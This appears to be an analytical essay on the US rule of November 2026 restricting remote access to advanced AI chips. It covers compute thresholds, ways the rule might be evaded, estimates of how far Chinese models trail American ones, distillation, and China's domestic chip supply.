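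Renting is the other big source of compute for China, because the 2023 rule left remote access unresolved. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, as companies there built data centres that supplied compute to China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled onward.

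Renting chips to Chinese customers was apparently legal, or at least the government wasn't stopping it. Renting suits RL and serving particularly well, since neither needs one very large site. Nvidia acted shortly before the government did. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, the company told data-centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Because this limited share rather than quantity, an operator with 100,000 chips could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers.

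### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released a much stricter rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Unusually, the announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

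The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. China is the most important of these countries, which also include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Following an executive order, the text uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules referred to AI.

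The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12 million across the chips (National Law Review, 2026). The owner or operator of a data centre that bought its chips for other customers must also get a licence if the data centre later starts renting that much compute to a Chinese company. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

Suppliers can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customers is a warning sign, and unless the supplier resolves it, the law presumes that the supplier knew. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and compute that another company uses to train or supply models for a Chinese one, so a Chinese developer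 can't avoid the requirement by hiring a foreign firm to do its training on the same chips.

The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exemption covers only systems that don't generate content, and that the compute must be used exclusively for that purpose. The owner of a video app could use rented chips to rank videos but not to run a chatbot on the same allocation. The operator has to file with the bureau. It is less clear whether the bureau can check how the chips are used afterwards, because recommender systems and language models run on the same hardware.

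Data centres that were already selling this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments already in transit could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December 2026. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their transactions monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The official summary doesn't name it, which may be partly because the rule also restores older licence requirements for whole groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

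### What fits under 12 million TPP

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The H800 that DeepSeek used has the same TPP, because Nvidia slowed its links to other chips but not its main arithmetic. The table compares DeepSeek's known clusters with the threshold.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
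|---|---|---|
| 512 H800s (RL for R1) | 8.1 million | 0.67 |
| 750 H100s or H200s | 11.9 million | 0.99 |
| 1,814 H800s (serving V3 and R1, February 2025) | 28.7 million | 2.4 |
| 2,048 H800s (pretraining V3) | 32.4 million | 2.7 |

Nvidia also sold a slower version of the H800 with a TPP of about 12,100. If DeepSeek had used that version, its RL cluster would still have been below the threshold and its pretraining cluster above it. The comparison is hypothetical because the rule concerns rented chips, and DeepSeek trained on chips that it or its parent controlled.

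A company renting similar clusters abroad today could do R1's RL without anyone needing a licence, but pretraining V3 the way DeepSeek did would require one. Someone trying to stop new base models while leaving smaller work alone would draw roughly the same line.

The threshold is weaker than it looks, though, because it limits how many chips a company can use at once but not for how long. V3's training took 2.79 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply for the same money in about 155 days, compared with the 55 or so that DeepSeek's pretraining took. Over a full year, 750 H100s running at about a third of their peak speed would do roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice V3's pretraining compute and slightly below the EU's threshold, but far below the 10^26 FLOP or more of the largest training runs in 2025. The rule therefore allows a company to build another V3 if it can wait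 about five months, while a frontier-sized run on 750 chips would take more than ten years.

TPP is also a poor measure of inference, for the same reason that the H20 passed the 2023 test. The B200, the generation after the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for R1 at 59 tokens a second per user, those 330 would generate about 890,000 tokens a second, compared with about 320,000 for 760 H200s. A Chinese company that rents the newer chips gets nearly three times as much output under the same limit.

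There is also some doubt about whether the 12 million limit applies to each customer from a restricted country or to all such customers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as compute provided to "a" company from a restricted country. Other lawyers write of "companies", and the bureau's explanation uses both forms. Without a licence, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies under the first reading, but to only one of them under the second. The second reading would make the rule far stricter, particularly for small developers that would otherwise never come near the threshold.

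### RL spread over several sites

The drafters anticipated that companies might divide their rentals among several sites, so the threshold counts compute across "linked data centers". According to The National Law Review, these are data centers that share computing resources or workloads. Katten says this includes digitally linked sites that balance work between them or copy data as a unified whole. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that a distributed cloud system can still exceed the threshold.

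This matters most for RL, because the chips that generate attempts don't have to be in one place. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five operators in different countries. One site updates the model's parameters, and the other four generate attempts and send back text and scores. Four-fifths of the chips are then generating attempts, as in the run by Khatri and colleagues. Each site has about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have about 55 million.

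On a natural reading, these sites share a workload and the developer needs them all to be licensed. In practice, each of the five operators would see a customer with 700 chips, and the customer would have linked the data centres itself with its own software. A supplier has to ask who a data centre's customers are, but the answer wouldn't show what those customers rent elsewhere. The rule makes the arrangement riskier, since a supplier that learned of it would have to stop. But finding it would probably take intelligence work or cooperation between competing operators.

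Pretraining is much harder to hide this way, because the chips have to exchange far more data. The rule therefore blocks large rented clusters better than it blocks RL on scattered ones, and it affects developers less as they devote more of their compute to RL. Even so, renting 50,000 H100s in blocks of 700 would take more than 70 separate contracts, which would be difficult to arrange without anyone noticing.

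### Serving from rented chips

The same threshold restricts inference. This change from the 2023 emphasis on training seems deliberate, since the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models.

A company serving many users would reach the limit quickly. Based on DeepSeek's figures from February 2025, 750 H800s would have handled about 41% of its traffic, or roughly 70 billion output tokens a day. That is enough for about 7 million people who each ask ten questions a day and get 1,000-token answers. If answers were ten times as long, the same chips would spend nearly all their time generating output instead of processing input, so they could produce about 110 billion tokens a day. But each person would need 100,000 tokens, so the chips could serve only about 1.1 million people. Longer reasoning makes the limit much tighter for a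 company that serves its users from abroad, though better software and newer chips loosen it.

The restriction depends on where a company is headquartered, so it also covers Chinese companies' business outside China. A Chinese cloud company that rents chips in Malaysia to serve Indonesian customers needs the same permission as one that serves users in Shanghai.

Open-weight models offer a way round the new requirement. It apparently doesn't apply when an American or European host runs DeepSeek's model for its own customers, because the host isn't providing compute to a Chinese company. The host keeps the fees, as it did before. Users in China benefit only if they can buy answers from abroad, and large purchases by a Chinese company might bring the host within the rule, which also covers supplying models to such companies.

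### Disputes over the rule

The strongest objection to the rule is legal. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had previously told companies that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers, but it now claims much of that power without the bill.

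The claim looks stronger for some parts of the rule than others. Requiring a licence to export a chip because of the buyer's intended use is an old practice, but requiring one from a foreign company whose chips are already in place, because it has signed a new customer, is closer to regulating a service. If a court struck down only the second requirement, suppliers would still need licences for new shipments to data centres they knew would serve Chinese companies, but existing centres could go on renting out the chips they had.

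The bureau also maintains that much of this was already illegal. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that the 2023 wording "for an entity" had always covered renting, when companies across Southeast Asia had invested on the assumption that it didn't. The bureau had moved in this direction in June 2026, when it restated that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence even outside China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. It also said then that genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules didn't have to stop using the chips they had.

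Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that this uncertainty makes it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period. An operator that applies for a licence might be admitting to a past violation, but one that doesn't apply has to drop its Chinese customers by 17 February or risk losing access to American chips. The firm adds that many operators have no contractual right to the customer information they now need. Dechert warns lenders that the loss of such customers could reduce the income and collateral behind data-centre loans.

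Chip designers also object to the rule, which makes it harder for factories to produce advanced chips for designers from a number of countries, to stop Chinese firms from having chips made abroad. Holland & Knight says that Israeli designers without prior approval will face immediate disruption. This restriction could matter more in the long run than the limit on renting, because a Chinese company that can't get its designs made abroad has to rely on China's own factories, whose output then limits both its RL and its serving.

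## What the record of Chinese developers shows

The record of Chinese developers is the closest thing to a test of the three views. They have able engineers and plenty of electricity, but since 2022 they have had fewer of the best chips than their American rivals. The test is rough because nobody knows how good their models would have been with unrestricted access to chips, and because restricted chips got through the export controls from the start.

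If building frontier models no longer requires large training clusters, Chinese models should stay close behind the best American ones, and losing rented chips should barely slow new releases. If compute limits capability, the gap should widen as American developers buy more chips, and a Chinese developer that loses compute should release its biggest models later. If compute mainly limits how widely a country can use AI, Chinese models should keep pace with American ones while Chinese services get worse.

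A steady gap is hard to interpret because it fits Amodei's view too. In his worked example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget always stays the same distance behind. A more useful test is whether the lag is as long as the difference in compute implies.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates express the gap between Chinese and American models in months, as the age of the American model that a new Chinese one matches. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating differences of up to a point as ties. On data up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every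 model that led the index was American.

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. From January to late May, open-weight models were four months behind on average. That figure is generous, because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap was six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI separately found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points corresponds to about seven months of progress.

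The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them unpublished. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, although it looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 100%. On an unpublished test that involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

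Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, which makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate this gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to about eight, which matches CAISI's. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers sometimes use outside hosts that run the models badly. This probably didn't affect CAISI's result, since it ran V4 Pro on chips it had rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

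The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared only cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model from February 2026. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a Claude model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that the result didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

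The next test gave some support for that caution. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. In a 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 exercises in exploiting software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average.

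A model can lag further behind on some skills than on others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

The highest recent figure, up to nine months, comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a late 2026 article in Tom's Hardware. It may turn out to be right, but it is a projection with no stated method, and nobody has measured it. The article starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and adds time for the new chip rule and for American efforts to block distillation. It also treats Epoch AI's figure for cyber skills as if it covered general ability.

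| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects, some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
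| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Projection, no stated method | Up to 9 months |

The estimates also measure the gap from different starting points. Suppose an American model comes out in January, a better one replaces it in March, and a Chinese model matches the January one in June. AISI would count five months, from the release of the matched model. Epoch AI would count three, because American models stayed at the January level until March. Epoch AI also averages the gap over every day, including the months between a country's releases, while AISI and CAISI measure it on the day a strong model appears.

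Comparisons made when a model is released can flatter it. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 had collapsed a lead that American officials put at six to 12 months. K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the time. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

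A gap in benchmark points can understate or overstate how far Chinese models trail American ones. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. That was the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and when leading models approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together even if one of them is much better at harder work. When the leader's score suddenly jumps, the gap in points can overstate the lag, because it widens at once while the gap in months grows only a day at a time. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 level with an American model released 3.4 months earlier, though it was 9 points below the newest one.

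Based on these estimates, Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind up to October 2026, and the gap was more likely to be near eight months on work that resembles a real job. Sources disagree on whether the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows it widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant.

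### A shorter lag than the compute difference implies

Amodei's 2025 figures implied that a developer with a half to a third of the leader's chips would lag by six to 9.5 months. He expected the difference in chips to grow, and it did, at least for the smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Zhipu did in the year to June 2025. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year and compute alone determines how good a model is, Zhipu should have been about 27 months behind. CAISI put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about six months behind. Even if public benchmarks understate the gap by half, the lag is much shorter than 27 months.

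Individual training runs show the same thing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, or about 11 times as much. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls fourfold a year, six months should account for only a factor of two. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but it would have to be far too high to explain the remaining difference.

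This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that compute limits capability. It is weaker evidence that frontier models no longer need much compute, because at least three other things could have shortened the lag.

Distillation is the most important of them, because an American company may have paid for part of the compute behind a Chinese model's ability. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Three American security agencies made similar accusations that month. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

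If each answer in these exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, distillation could have drawn on 200 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That is far too little to pretrain a large model, but it would be a very large supply of worked examples for later training.

Better methods could also explain the short lag, and Moonshot credits its own engineering. If Chinese developers need much less compute than American ones for the same result, that is the best available evidence that large clusters matter less. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the gains come from better methods or from distillation, because developers publish their architectures more readily than their training data.

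The last explanation is that Chinese developers had more good chips than the rules were meant to allow. According to IFP figures in an analysis that Hindustan Times carried, rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have also stockpiled Nvidia chips. So the record up to November 2026 shows what Chinese developers could do with a reduced and partly illicit supply, but little about what they could do without that supply.

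### The delays of late 2026

The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 is a sharper test because it threatens the quarter of that supply that is rented. Most of what outsiders know about its effects comes from anonymous sources, who mostly describe what they expect to happen.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was behind schedule (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them partly blamed better American defences against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

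The rule took effect less than two weeks before the end of the month in which Zhipu had planned to release the model, so the original delay is poor evidence of the rule's effect. The later delay is also weak evidence, because it is one person's forecast.

The claim about Moonshot is also conditional. One person with knowledge of its operations said Moonshot expected the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute, because capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The same person guessed that Kimi K4 might slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027.

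Moonshot hasn't lost that compute entirely, since operators that already rent to Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence. It was also looking for chips to rent in Europe. But The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, $150 million would buy about 27 times the chip-hours that went into V3. Blackwell chips probably cost more to rent, but each also does more computation per hour.

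If the time between releases is inversely proportional to compute, a doubling implies that about half of Moonshot's usable training compute is abroad. The effect on China as a whole should be smaller. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, a country that loses a quarter of its supply needs about three more months to reach the same level. If it also lost its smuggled chips, it would need five to seven more months. This calculation is crude, but adding three months to a gap of about six gives roughly the nine months that Tom's Hardware projected.

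Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. These on-the-record statements are better evidence than the anonymous ones, because listed companies can get into trouble for misleading investors. But both men had reasons to lower expectations, and neither said how long the delays would be.

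Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, compared with the roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the release would support the view that developers can do without large pretraining runs. Otherwise, GLM-5.4 looks like a stopgap from a developer short of compute and waiting for a new base model.

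There are also older signs of a shortage. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said in a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times that a lack of compute was partly why research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, reportedly to free chips for training. As in 2025, DeepSeek put its research ahead of its users, so they felt the shortage first. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, that the effect on firms like his, which build products on AI, had been minimal because few of them train their own models.

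### Distillation limits and compute limits act on different stages

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA (2026) that he expects the American crackdown on distillation to have the nearer-term effect, slowing the updates that developers release between flagships. He thinks American limits on rented compute will slow the flagships themselves, through a major impact on the large pretraining runs they need.

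An update usually keeps the same base model and adds more post-training, the later stage that includes RL and learning from worked examples. Answers copied from a stronger model help most at this stage because they show the model being trained how to approach problems it would almost never solve by chance. A developer that loses access to these answers has to produce its own examples through more attempts, more checking or more paid experts, and the loss affects it within a few months. The RL itself can still run on small or scattered clusters, where the new rule is hard to enforce.

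A new base model, by contrast, could take about a year to train on the 750 H100s that a company can rent without a licence. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If K3 processed the same amount of text and used the same share of its parameters for each token, it would have needed about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly what 750 H100s can do in a year. Developers need a new base model only every year or so, so the effect of losing rented clusters might not show until well into 2027.

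The division isn't exact. GLM-5.5 is a flagship, and defences against distillation are reportedly part of the reason it was delayed. A flagship also needs post-training before release, so a developer can finish pretraining on time and still release the model late. Developers can also switch to distilling other models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy.

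Still, timing helps separate the causes. If Chinese models fell further behind in late 2026, before the February deadline, the loss of distillation is the more likely reason. A gap that opened only in the second half of 2027, when flagship models came out late or no larger than before, would point to compute.

### Training on Chinese chips

The effect of losing rented compute depends on whether Chinese chips can replace it. DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal*. Wu says Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary. Neither company has shown results yet.

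Brookings reported that Zhipu relied entirely on domestic chips for GLM-5, released in February 2026. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. Kimi K2.5, from a company that rents Nvidia chips abroad, had scored 148.2 two weeks before. If Brookings is right, Chinese chips were good enough to train a strong model, though not one at the frontier. The *Journal* reports that the top Chinese laboratories still relied on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially for the intensive early training.

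Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's newest. According to Tom's Hardware, the forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin. The gap in memory speed is smaller, at 4 trillion bytes a second against about 20 trillion. Huawei's chips should therefore compare better at serving users and generating RL attempts, which depend more on memory speed than pretraining does.

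Huawei can partly make up for slow chips by linking more of them together, but it can't produce enough of them. It planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers want. If these are about as fast as the 950DT, each would have roughly half the TPP of an H100, and the year's output would equal about 380,000 H100s. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Huawei has put many of its chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest, but it has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site.

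Manufacturing limits the supply of Chinese AI chips. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, can't produce the most advanced chips and is expanding slowly, largely because it struggles to buy the best chipmaking tools. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. A shortage of this memory would hold back RL and serving as much as pretraining.

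UBS, a bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That wouldn't necessarily give China more processors for training, because the domestic share also rises when imports stop, even if the total supply shrinks.

China has other short-term options. Large numbers of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and the government could let them in. Middlemen might find chips to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The large technology companies can also draw on their stockpiles. Laboratories that depend on investors could lose funding as well as time if a model is delayed.

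### What to look for in 2027

By early December 2026, the rule was about two weeks old, and its grace period for existing operators had more than two months left. No published measure of the gap covers a model trained under the rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

The most informative comparison will be between Chinese developers. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei. American defences against distillation affect all four. If Moonshot's flagship models are delayed after February while DeepSeek's arrive on time, the likely cause is lost compute. Similar delays at all four companies would more likely be due to the distillation defences or some other shared problem.

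The case that large clusters no longer matter would be strongest if K4 and GLM-5.5 came out within a few months of their original dates, without large rented clusters, and stayed within about eight months of the frontier on unpublished tests. Another strong result on public benchmarks would be weaker evidence. If compute does limit capability, the gap on those unpublished tests should pass about ten months and stay there over several releases. A single nine-month gap wouldn't show much, since the gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023.

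If compute mainly limits how widely a country can use AI, new Chinese models should keep appearing on time and score well, while their developers cap usage, raise prices or leave most of the serving to foreign hosts. Testing this would require data on the volume of AI use inside China, which is harder to measure than benchmark scores.

V5 is the release people are most likely to misread. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Huawei chips and it comes close to the frontier, that would show American export controls can't keep China from getting enough compute for at least one flagship model. It wouldn't show that compute doesn't matter, particularly if DeepSeek needed a very large number of Huawei's scarce chips and cut back its chatbot to get them. A failure would be just as ambiguous, since a first long run on unfamiliar hardware can fail because of software problems that the next run would avoid.
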